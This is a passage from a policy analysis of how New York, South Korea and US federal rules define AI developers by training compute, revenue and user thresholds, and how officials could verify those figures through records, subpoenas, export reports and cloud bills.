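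A hearing could also settle, for a later lawsuit, whether a company crossed the threshold. In *Ryan v. New York Telephone Company* (1984), the Court of Appeals held that an agency's finding can bind a party in court if the party had a full and fair opportunity to contest it. If a hearing finds that a company crossed 10^26, the Attorney General could therefore argue that the company can't dispute the finding in court. The company would reply that it had little reason to pay for a full defence against a penalty of $1,000 a day. That is a reasonable reply, but a company that expects a lawsuit still has good reason to contest the finding as fully as it would if the larger penalties were already at stake.

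### A company that says it is below the threshold

Suppose a company with $700 million in revenue in 2026 sells a chatbot to New Yorkers and doesn't register by 1 January 2027. DIGIT notices that the company isn't on the list and writes to ask why. The company replies that training took 8.8 × 10^25 operations.

The company could have ignored the letter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives DIGIT no power to subpoena records or inspect a developer's systems. It also doesn't clearly penalize a false reply. The daily penalty covers false information in a disclosure statement, which this company hasn't filed, and the ban on misleading statements is as narrow as California's.

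DIGIT would have to use a law other than the RAISE Act to demand the training records. The Financial Services Law lets the head of the department issue subpoenas, but legislators wrote it for financial companies, so an AI developer might dispute that it applies. DIGIT could instead start a hearing, since the State Administrative Procedure Act lets hearing officers issue subpoenas, but it would then be accusing the company before seeing the evidence.

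Referring the matter to the Attorney General may work better. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law allows the Attorney General to issue subpoenas to investigate repeated or persistent illegality in business, and months of operating without a required registration could qualify. The Court of Appeals held in *Myerson v. Lentini Brothers Moving & Storage* (1973) that an agency must show authority, relevance and some basis for its inquiry before it can enforce a subpoena. A widely used chatbot, $700 million in revenue and an unsupported claim about compute should meet that test. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November and is still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

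Suppose the records show that the company counted only pre-training, and that reinforcement learning took another 1.6 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.04 × 10^26. New York's definition, like California's, includes reinforcement learning, so if both figures are accurate, the state can show that the company meets the compute threshold without arguing about chip utilisation.

If the company remained unregistered from 1 January to 30 June 2027, it would owe $181,000 in daily penalties, plus its share of DIGIT's costs. Penalties for a full year would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. That is too little to deter these companies, so the penalty's main use is to bring the dispute before a decision-maker.

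The Attorney General could ask for much more. If the company had published no safety framework and released a new model in March without a transparency report, the maximum would be $4 million, provided the second failure counts as a "subsequent" violation. The company would probably argue that a violation is subsequent only if it follows a ruling on an earlier one, which would reduce the maximum to $2 million. Section 214 of the Civil Practice Law and Rules would probably give the Attorney General three years to sue.

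If the company instead admits to 2 × 10^26 operations but says it had only $480 million in revenue, it would have only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer and wouldn't have to register. DIGIT might not learn that the company existed until it released a model. Section 1427, like SB 53, provides no penalty for a smaller developer that neglects its duties.

An employee could resolve either version of the dispute. The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. Section 740 also covers individual contractors, and its protection isn't limited to people who work on safety. An engineer who ran the company's training cluster would have a clearer claim to protection in New York than under California's SB 53.

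### What DIGIT could require by rule

Section 1429 authorises DIGIT to make rules to implement the act and to consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. DIGIT has broader power over companies that register, because section 1428 requires their statements to contain "all the information required by the office". It could therefore use the registration form to ask for each model's training compute, the group's revenue in the previous year, and how the developer calculated these figures.

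Developers would worry about confidentiality because the act exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from New York's Freedom of Information Law, but not disclosure statements. To keep information in a statement confidential, a developer would have to rely on that law's general exemption for trade secrets. DIGIT could reduce the problem by asking for compute to two significant figures, as the European Commission does, since a rounded total reveals little about a model's design.

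DIGIT could also make rules on how to count compute, such as whether generating synthetic data counts towards the total or how to estimate utilisation. It couldn't change the 10^26 threshold, because the legislature set it in the statute.

A rule for companies that deny having a frontier model would be harder to write. Section 1425 limits the act to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York. If DIGIT ordered a company that had trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations to file a compute estimate, the company could reply that the act doesn't apply to it. It could cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which the Court of Appeals struck down state smoking rules because an agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature.

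DIGIT has more authority over a company that admits to having a frontier model but says its revenue is too low to meet the threshold. The act already covers that company, so DIGIT could probably require a short notice giving its revenue. The Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity regulation similarly requires companies claiming an exemption to file a notice with the department, which can require this because it already supervises them.

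The legislature could extend the idea by requiring a notice from any developer with a model above, say, 5 × 10^25 operations. Some companies would dispute that threshold too, but they would have less reason to lie if crossing it only meant filling in a form. DIGIT would then have a figure to check for every company near the main threshold.

### The cost test New York dropped

Under the version of the act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, the state would have had to prove different facts. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) says this version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. A "large developer" had trained at least one frontier model and spent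 more than $100 million in total on training compute.

Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement kept the test based on the number of computing operations, dropped the cost tests and the rule on distilled models, and defined large developers by revenue. Legislators had agreed to amend the act when Hochul signed the original version, and the changes brought it closer to California's law.

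| What the state had to establish | December 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used for the model | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Cost of the model's compute | More than $100 million | Not needed |
| For a distilled model | That its parent was a frontier model, and that its own compute cost more than $5 million | No separate test |
| Size of the developer | More than $100 million spent on training compute | More than $500 million in group revenue the previous year |

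The cost test required a second calculation as well as the first. Performing 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent utilisation. That costs $140 million at $2 an hour, but $98 million at $1.40. Two companies could therefore perform the same training run, and only the one paying more for its chips would be covered. If a company owned its chips, the state would also have to decide how much of their purchase price, electricity and maintenance to charge to one model.

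Cost has an advantage as evidence because an auditor can check a cloud company's invoices without knowing how a model works. A bill for $300 million in training compute would have shown that a developer was well over the $100 million threshold. But the state would still have needed to prove how many operations the training used, so invoices couldn't have replaced the training logs.

The rule on distilled models would have been the hardest to enforce. Suppose a start-up spent $6 million training a small model on the outputs of another company's closed model. To show that the rule covered the start-up, the state would have needed to get the parent model's compute and cost figures from the other company, which wasn't accused of anything. It would also have had to show that the start-up's use of the outputs counted as distillation.

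Dropping the rule made the act easier to enforce but narrower. At $2 an hour and 40 percent utilisation, $6 million buys about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, far below 10^26. The March version therefore excludes the start-up's model, however capable, unless the parent's compute counts as part of its training, and there is no suggestion in the text that it does.

The switch to revenue also changed which companies count as large. A laboratory that had spent $400 million on training and earned nothing would have been a large developer under the first version, but under the second it has only the lighter duties and doesn't have to register.

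### RAISE Act 2.0

New York legislators are now trying to bring such companies back under the law. In late October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, which would also cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years. The bill is meant to reach well-funded companies that haven't yet released a product, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

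A company that spent $250 million in the first year, $350 million in the second and $450 million in the third would qualify, with $1.05 billion in total, even if it were years from its first sale. To prove that it qualifies, the state would need the company's accounts and a rule for deciding which costs belong to model development. Chips used for training clearly do, but salaries are harder to classify, as are chips that train models at night and serve customers during the day. If $60 million of that total went on serving customers, the company would fall below the threshold.

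Three years of spending is hard to conceal completely, because investors, suppliers and tax authorities will have seen parts of it. The state would still have to prove that the company had a frontier model, so the new test would be an alternative to proving revenue but not compute.

The bill would also require a senior officer to certify the company's filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. If DIGIT added compute and revenue to the form, certification would make those figures more reliable, because an executive who has to sign personally is likely to ask how the engineers calculated them. But it would not affect a company that doesn't file. A requirement to certify the reasons for not registering would be more useful in a threshold dispute.

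Penalties would rise to as much as $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a company just under the threshold by its own count would have good reason to register anyway. State-licensed examiners would review developers' safety practices and risk assessments. StateScoop doesn't mention them checking whether an unregistered company should have registered.

As of early December 2026, neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill. New York's two-year legislative term ends on 31 December, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January.

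### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois has already enacted an audit requirement in SB 315. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, when large frontier developers must begin filing disclosure statements, and requires annual independent audits from 2028. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes these as safety compliance audits. Auditors assume the law applies to the developer and examine whether the developer does what the law and its own safety framework require.

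An audit could still find that a company that has accepted coverage is wrong about which of its models meet the compute threshold. Suppose a developer files because it used 3 × 10^26 operations to train one model, but says it used only 9 × 10^25 to train a second. To check whether the company applied its safety framework to all its frontier models, the auditor needs to know which models those are. If the auditor asks for both models' training records instead of relying on the company's list, they might find that the second model reached 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is also a frontier model.

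A company that says its only model took 9 × 10^25 operations would never hire the auditor. Illinois could address this by requiring any developer that claims to be just under the threshold to have its compute figure independently checked. This would be a much smaller job than a safety audit, since the accountant or engineer would need only the training records and a rule for what to count.

Illinois officials will also be able to consult New York's public list. The two states use the same compute and revenue thresholds, so a company that registers only in New York will have to explain why it did not register in Illinois. It might have a good reason, such as not offering its model there, but it could hardly claim that its model was too small.

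## South Korea: a ministry applies compute, revenue and user thresholds

The Ministry of Science and ICT applies two sets of thresholds under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. Whether a developer has safety duties depends partly on training compute, while a foreign company must appoint a representative in Korea if it meets a revenue or user threshold. A company can have one obligation without the other. An enforcement decree sets the numbers, so the government can change them without a new law.

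### Compute is one of three conditions

Article 32 of the Act requires developers of certain AI to assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and send the results to the ministry. The duties apply only if the AI meets three conditions, as the Business Software Alliance, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, sets out in BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026):

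- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- it could do serious and widespread harm to people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights

Unlike the EU's rule, the Korean conditions include no presumption that a model above the compute threshold is covered. A developer could admit to using 3 × 10^26 operations but deny that its model poses a widespread risk, and the ministry would have to judge the risk because it couldn't settle the question by calculation. Whether a model meets the technology condition can also change over time. A model that is among the most advanced in 2026 may be ordinary by 2029, and its developer could then argue that the duties no longer apply.

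Article 32 does not apply to a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, however capable it is. Unlike the European Commission, the ministry cannot designate a model below the threshold. A bill that Kim Sung-won and other lawmakers introduced on 3 August would let the state designate models that threaten national security or public safety, as An Se-jun (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

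Two officials said in January that the safety duties did not yet apply to anyone. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, said that no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026). His statement could be true even if some models had passed 10^26 operations, because the criteria also include technology and risk. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung made the stronger claim that no AI with about 10^26 operations existed, according to ZDNet Korea's *"글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다"* (2026).

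Ryu's flat denial is doubtful. At 40 percent utilisation, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and the company had had it for 18 months when Ryu spoke. xAI may not have used every chip for one model, but neither article gives a calculation to support the denial.

### What counts towards 10^26

The ministry has drafted a notice on how to carry out the Article 32 duties, including what to count as training compute. The version BSA reviewed in August 2026 counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning", but allows developers to leave out computation that made "no substantial contribution" to improving the AI's capabilities.

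Including pre-processing could put a developer over the threshold if it uses one AI model to select training data for another. If a model with 30 billion parameters processes 100 trillion tokens of web text to select the best pages, its forward passes take about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6 percent of the threshold. That would put a developer with 9.6 × 10^25 operations of other training over the threshold.

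The exclusion for compute that made no "substantial" contribution can instead lower the total. Suppose a developer's records show 1.08 × 10^26 operations, including 1.2 × 10^25 spent on a branch of training that improved the model only slightly. If that contribution wasn't substantial, the total falls to 9.6 × 10^25. BSA reasonably objects that the draft doesn't define the term. The developer will be the first to decide what to leave out, and it has a strong incentive to find that the branch achieved little.

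The draft also covers a business whose "substantial modification" of someone else's AI makes that AI meet the conditions, but it doesn't define that term either. If a start-up adds 4 × 10^24 operations to an open model that took 9.7 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^26. The start-up could then have all the safety duties, while the original developer, which did 96 percent of the training, would have none. In the EU, a modification that small wouldn't make the start-up a provider.

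BSA argues that a company in this position can't assess risks from training it took no part in, and that its duties should cover only the risks of its own changes. The start-up may not know that it has crossed the threshold, because it needs the original developer's compute figure to work out the total. Requiring developers of open models to publish that figure would solve this part of the problem.

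These rules may change. In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group to review the Act, and BSA, a member, expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still an appropriate criterion. BSA wants the ministry to delay the notice until the group finishes. A delay would spare companies from preparing for rules that may not last, but it would leave them without a binding definition of training compute in the meantime. The ministry's existing guidelines interpret the Act but are not binding, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

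### When a foreign company needs a representative

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so the ministry needs a way to reach companies with no presence in the country. Article 36 requires a foreign AI business without an address or office in Korea to appoint a representative there if it meets any one of four tests in Article 29 of the decree. The lawyer Lee Su-kyung (2026) lists them in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*:

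- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- a past fine under Article 43(1)(3) of the Act, which punishes companies that ignore a corrective order

Companies count revenue from the previous business year and convert foreign revenue into won at that year's average exchange rate, so published dollar equivalents are only a guide. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) put 1 trillion won at $681 million on the day the Act took effect, and the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* puts it at $662 million. A company with steady revenue of $690 million would meet the total-revenue test in a year when the average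 rate was 1,470 won to the dollar, but not in a year when it was 1,430.

Suppose a Canadian company with no Korean office runs a photo-editing app that includes AI tools. Its business year is the calendar year, and its revenue in 2026 was $690 million, at an average exchange rate of 1,430 won to the dollar. This revenue included $4 million from credits that customers buy to generate images and $300 million from subscriptions that combine ordinary editing with AI tools. From October to December, an average of 1.1 million people in Korea opened the app each day, and 300,000 of them used an AI tool.

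| Test | Threshold | The company's figure | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, 2026 | 1 trillion won | 987 billion won | No |
| AI-service revenue, 2026 | 10 billion won | 5.7 billion won from credits alone, 435 billion won with all subscriptions | Depends on the subscriptions |
| Average daily users in Korea, October to December 2026 | 1 million | 300,000 using AI tools, 1.1 million opening the app | Depends on who is a user |
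| Past fine | Any under Article 43(1)(3) | None | No |

The company needs a representative in 2027 if the answer to either uncertain question is yes. It would struggle to avoid needing one, because attributing just 1 percent of its subscription revenue to AI would bring its total AI revenue to $7 million, slightly more than 10 billion won.

### Separating AI revenue and Korean users

Few companies' accounts show AI revenue separately, and when a subscription includes both AI and other features, any split of its revenue is partly a choice. A company could base the split on the price difference between plans with and without AI, the share of customers who use the AI tools, or AI's share of its costs. These methods can produce very different totals. The ministry also has little precedent. The total-revenue and user tests resemble those in Korea's privacy law, but the AI-service test is new,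 according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*.

It is unclear whether AI revenue from outside Korea counts. Korea JoongAng Daily describes the 10 billion won test as "domestic sales". In Lee Su-kyung's account of the decree, only the user test refers to Korea, which suggests that worldwide AI revenue counts. That reading would be easier to apply, because the company wouldn't have to divide its revenue by country. It would also make the threshold very low, since a foreign company with $7 million in worldwide AI revenue would need a representative even if it had only a handful of Korean customers.

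The user test requires dividing users by country. Samsung Electronics gives ChatGPT to employees around the world, according to Segye Ilbo's *대화 상대 넘어 ‘일하는 AI’로… 기업용 챗GPT 이용 28배 폭증*. Its staff in Texas work for a Korean customer but are not really users in Korea. The location of a person's internet connection is a better guide than the billing address, although it miscounts people who use software to hide their location. People who talk to a Korean shop's chatbot may not know that a foreign model runs it, and the shop may be the only customer the model's developer can identify. European companies have taken similar disputes over user counts to court.

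Outside estimates can help when a service is far from the threshold. Segye Ilbo cites a research firm's estimate that ChatGPT had 17.1 million monthly users in Korea in August 2026. ChatGPT would average 1 million daily users if one in 17 of them used it on an average day, so it almost certainly meets the test. Claude had an estimated 1.5 million monthly users and would need two-thirds of them to use it on an average day. Monthly figures can't settle Claude's case, because someone who visits once counts the same as someone who visits daily.

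Few cases will probably depend on the user count. A company with 1 trillion won in total revenue needs a representative however few Koreans use its service, and its audited accounts are enough to prove its revenue. The AI-service revenue test matters only for companies below that level, and the user test only for those that also have less than 10 billion won in AI revenue, such as the maker of a popular free app. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends dropping the revenue and user triggers.

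### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

When the Act took effect, Korea JoongAng Daily named OpenAI and Google as companies that met the criteria for appointing a representative. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reported in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* that by 7 August only Anthropic had both appointed one and notified the ministry. Google had applied and was adding to its filing, and OpenAI hadn't finished the process.

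Anthropic probably qualified through revenue. The research firm's figures imply that Claude had about 120,000 monthly users in Korea in August 2025, so it is very unlikely to have averaged a million daily users by the end of that year.

Legal disputes are most likely to be over whether a company has a presence in Korea, rather than over its size. Article 36 covers companies without an address or office in the country, but OpenAI has a Korean office and Anthropic opened one in Seoul in June 2026. A ministry official told Lee Na-yeon that what matters is who actually runs the service, so a company may need a representative even if it has a Korean subsidiary. This reading fits the rule's purpose, since a local sales office may have no authority over the product, but it fits the wording less well. A company could argue that Article 36 doesn't apply to it, whatever its revenue, because it has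 an office in Seoul.

No company appears to have made that argument publicly. People in the industry told Lee Na-yeon that the large companies had delayed filing because they were already talking to the ministry and didn't see it as urgent, and that some were waiting to see whether the rules would change. A bill introduced in May would require companies with a Korean subsidiary to give that subsidiary priority when choosing their representative, and a government agency has commissioned a study on clarifying the criteria. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of 2026 and urge them to file.

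### How the ministry can check

Companies assess for themselves whether the Act's duties apply. A company unsure whether its AI is "high-impact", the Act's category for sensitive uses such as medical care and hiring, can ask the ministry for confirmation under Article 33. The ministry has 30 days to reply and can take another 30, according to *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026). By September it had received only about ten requests, according to *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026).

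Article 33 doesn't cover training compute. A developer unsure whether it has reached 10^26 operations can instead consult the ministry's support desk, which gives confidential and anonymous advice. Anonymity makes developers more willing to ask, but the ministry may learn that a developer is close to the threshold without learning which one.

If the ministry suspects a violation, it can open a fact-finding investigation under Article 40. It can do so after discovering a potential violation itself or receiving a report or complaint, according to a guide from the legal publisher Chambers. The ministry can demand documents and inspect premises, DIGITIMES reported before the Act took effect. Because the power covers potential violations, the ministry apparently doesn't have to prove that a model reached 10^26 operations before asking for the training records.

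Complaints may be of limited use to the ministry. The September 2025 draft of the decree allowed it to skip an investigation if it judged that someone had complained for personal gain, according to Asia Business Daily. The ministry could therefore dismiss complaints from competitors, which often have the expertise to spot an implausible compute figure but nearly always have something to gain.

Foreign developers are harder to investigate because their training logs and chips are usually abroad, where Korean officials have no right to enter buildings. The representative gives the ministry someone in Korea to contact, and any violation the representative commits in carrying out its tasks counts as the company's. Lee Su-kyung lists those tasks as submitting the results of safety measures, requesting confirmation of high-impact status and supporting the duties for high-impact AI. They don't include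 keeping compute records or reporting the revenue and user figures that made the appointment necessary. The ministry could ask for those figures on the notification form, which for now requires only the representative's name and contact details.

If a company never appoints a representative, the ministry has no one in Korea to question. This is less of an obstacle to proving total revenue than to proving compute, because the ministry can prove most companies' total revenue from their published accounts.

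### Small fines and a grace period

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, which Mok converts to $20,400. The decree sets a flat fine of 20 million won for failing to appoint a representative, whether it is the company's first violation or its third. For a company with 1 trillion won in annual revenue, that fine is 0.002 percent of revenue.

A breach of the high-impact rules leads to a fine only if the company ignores a corrective order, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). The order matters more than the fine because the ministry can also tell a company to stop the conduct. A company that objects to a fine within 60 days can have a court decide it under Korea's general law on administrative fines, and the court could have to rule on the company's revenue or user count.

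None of this is likely to happen before 2027. The ministry has suspended both fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year from 22 January 2026, except in cases such as deaths or serious human rights violations, as ZDNet Korea reported in *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026). The duties already apply, so a foreign company that meets one of the tests and hasn't appointed a representative is breaking the law, though it faces no immediate fine.

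Delaying fines while companies learn new rules makes sense. Suspending investigations is harder to justify, because the ministry could have spent the year collecting compute and revenue figures without punishing anyone. Unless companies agree to provide those figures, the ministry will start enforcement knowing little more about who meets the thresholds than it did when the Act took effect.

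## United States federal rules: evidence from the companies that supply computing power

The US government began collecting information about large training runs in early 2024, but President Trump revoked the order behind the programme a year later.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the Commerce Department on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They had to describe their training activities, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired, developed or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power to the department.

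The order set the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second but didn't specify a number format. The threshold was roughly the combined peak speed of 101,000 H100 chips working with 16-bit numbers. xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s would have been just below the threshold at the chips' 16-bit peak, but almost twice the threshold at their 8-bit peak.

In January 2024 the department also proposed duties for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. US providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) recommended that providers keep similar records on American customers using compute on the scale of the most advanced models. Without such records, the cloud duties would have done little to help the department check reports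 from the American developers the order mainly covered.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the developer and cluster reports quarterly. A US company would have had to notify the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

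Regular reports would have let officials compare plans with results. If a company reported a planned run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations in January and a finished run of 9 × 10^25 in July, the bureau could have asked what had changed. The bureau could also demand information from a company that never reported, because the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the government demand information from industry for national defence, whether or not a company has crossed a compute threshold, and makes wilful refusal a crime.

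In January 2024, the White House said the department was already compelling reports from developers, and the bureau ran a pilot survey that year. The government doesn't appear to have published which companies answered or what compute figures they gave. When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, neither the quarterly reports nor the cloud duties had become final rules. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the information, but the survey power came from the 1950 act, which Congress has to renew periodically.

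The order's duties for cloud providers never took effect, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* overstates the evidence when it says the order shows that reporting by these providers is feasible in practice. The order is better evidence that a government can ask developers for figures than that it can check them.

### The 2026 rule on remote access

The federal government now requires evidence from suppliers of computing power for a different purpose. US export controls stop companies based in China from buying the most advanced American chips, but Chinese companies could rent time on those chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts such rentals. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

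An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter has "knowledge" that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to computing power with an "aggregate total processing performance" of more than 12 million. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

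Total processing performance, or TPP, is a score for a single chip. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate × bit length

The rate is in trillions per second, and it is doubled to count the multiplication and the addition in each step separately. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles but the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same. The rule therefore avoids the uncertainty about number formats in the 2023 cluster threshold.

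Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips in a group. It exceeds the 12 million threshold with 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. An earlier federal rule, which the government never enforced, would have let exporters send a customer more than twice that much TPP each year without a licence.

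The total can include chips in several data centres if the centres share work as a single system. Suppose a Chinese-owned company rents 500 H100s in Japan and 300 in South Korea. Neither group exceeds the threshold alone, but together they come to about 12.7 million TPP, so whether the company exceeds it depends on whether the sites are linked. It is less clear whether an operator must add up the chips rented by unrelated customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as access for one restricted company, while WilmerHale refers to access for restricted "companies". If unrelated customers are counted together, two Chinese firms that each rent 400 H100s at one site would exceed the threshold.

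### What the seller has to know

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. A seller therefore can't avoid the rule by lacking proof. The seller is expected to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, and to be able to show the results to the bureau.

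The seller may also have to consider whom those customers are training models for. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule covers access for an unrestricted company that is training models for a restricted one. Even if a data centre correctly reported that its tenant was a Singaporean company with Singaporean owners, the seller would need a licence if it had reason to know that the tenant was using enough chips to train a model for a company in Beijing.

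If a data centre refuses or is unable to answer a seller's questions, that is a warning sign. The rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. The seller can find the information elsewhere, apply for a licence or cancel the sale.

This presumption works because the seller needs permission to complete a profitable transaction. New York's regulator is in a weaker position when it writes to an unregistered AI developer, because the developer can ignore the letter and keep selling its product. A state could borrow the federal approach by requiring cloud companies to ask their largest customers whether they have registered, and to report any that refuse to answer. A refusal would give officials a reason to ask for records, though it wouldn't prove that the customer had trained a frontier model.

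If a data centre starts giving restricted companies access above the threshold after delivery, whoever controls the chips must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. When a new shipment doesn't need a licence, the seller must warn the buyer that one may be required later. Data centres that were already providing such access before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. The bureau can also notify a company directly that particular shipments need a licence, so it doesn't always have to rely on the company's own assessment.

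The rule exempts computing used only for recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. To use the exemption, the supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made. The supplier therefore needs to know what the computing is used for as well as who the customer is, and it can't work out the use from a chip's TPP.

The bureau may not have the legal authority for all of this. In 2009 and 2014 it said that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but that the bill hasn't become law. WilmerHale interprets the bureau's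 past support for the bill as a sign that the bureau thought it needed new authority. The duty to license computing services at existing data centres looks more vulnerable to this objection than the duty to license new chip shipments, which is ordinary export control.

### Capacity and operations

The 12 million TPP threshold measures how fast the available chips can run, not how many operations a customer performs with them or how many of those operations train a model. Someone who rents 758 H100s for a day has access to the same TPP as someone who rents them for a year.

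The following comparison assumes 40 percent utilisation for the first two rows and uses DeepSeek-V3's published model size and token count for the third.

| Chips and time | Aggregate TPP | Above 12 million? | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 H100s for one week | 12.7 million | Yes | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| 700 H100s for two years | 11.1 million | No | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s for 54 days | 32.4 million | Yes | 3.3 × 10^24 |

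The second group never reaches the export threshold, but if the customer used it continuously to train one model, that model would pass the EU's 10^25 threshold after about 14 months. At the same utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. A licence application under the export rule is therefore very weak evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model.

The rule is also of little use to a regulator in California or New York because, according to National Law Review, it doesn't apply to chips in data centres inside the United States. But it does create one useful set of records on American companies abroad. Exporters generally need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. In that case the exporter must file monthly reports giving the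 companies involved, their parents, the type, number and TPP of the chips, and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Suppose those reports show that an American developer received 20,000 B200s in Malaysia. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 64 days. If the developer had told a state that it owned too few chips to train a frontier model, the reports would contradict that claim. But the Export Control Reform Act generally keeps such information confidential, so state officials couldn't count on seeing it.

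### Cloud bills and usage records

Officials trying to establish training compute could look for evidence outside the developer in four places.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it misses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and usage records | Chip-hours for each customer | The customer's own chips, other providers, the model being trained | Providers already keep them |
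| Chip sales | Number and type of chips bought | Rented chips and how anyone uses them | Sellers keep records; governments receive some |
| Electricity | Energy a site uses | Utilisation and type of work | Meters exist; reliable detection of AI training doesn't |
| Monitoring on the chip | Operations performed | Which operations count under the law | Basic counters exist; secure meters are a proposal |

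Cloud records are the most useful of these today. Heim and colleagues explain that providers have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. A provider could probably use these to distinguish a large training run from other work and estimate the run's total compute. It couldn't tell what data the customer used without access to the customer's code and files, but applying a compute threshold doesn't require knowing what the data was.

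In the California example of a developer that denies being covered, the training logs show 91 million H100 chip-hours. If the developer rented the chips, the cloud company's invoices could confirm those hours independently of the developer. At 40 percent utilisation, the hours would support the Attorney General's figure of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. The developer could still be below the 10^26 threshold if it spent more than 23 percent of the hours on experiments, serving customers or other models.

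A small bill can be more conclusive than a large one. In 25 million chip-hours, H100s working with 16-bit numbers can perform at most 8.9 × 10^25 operations at peak speed. A developer that could prove it had used no other chips and had trained entirely in that format would show that its model was below 10^26 operations. A company could therefore use cloud records to rebut a mistaken accusation.

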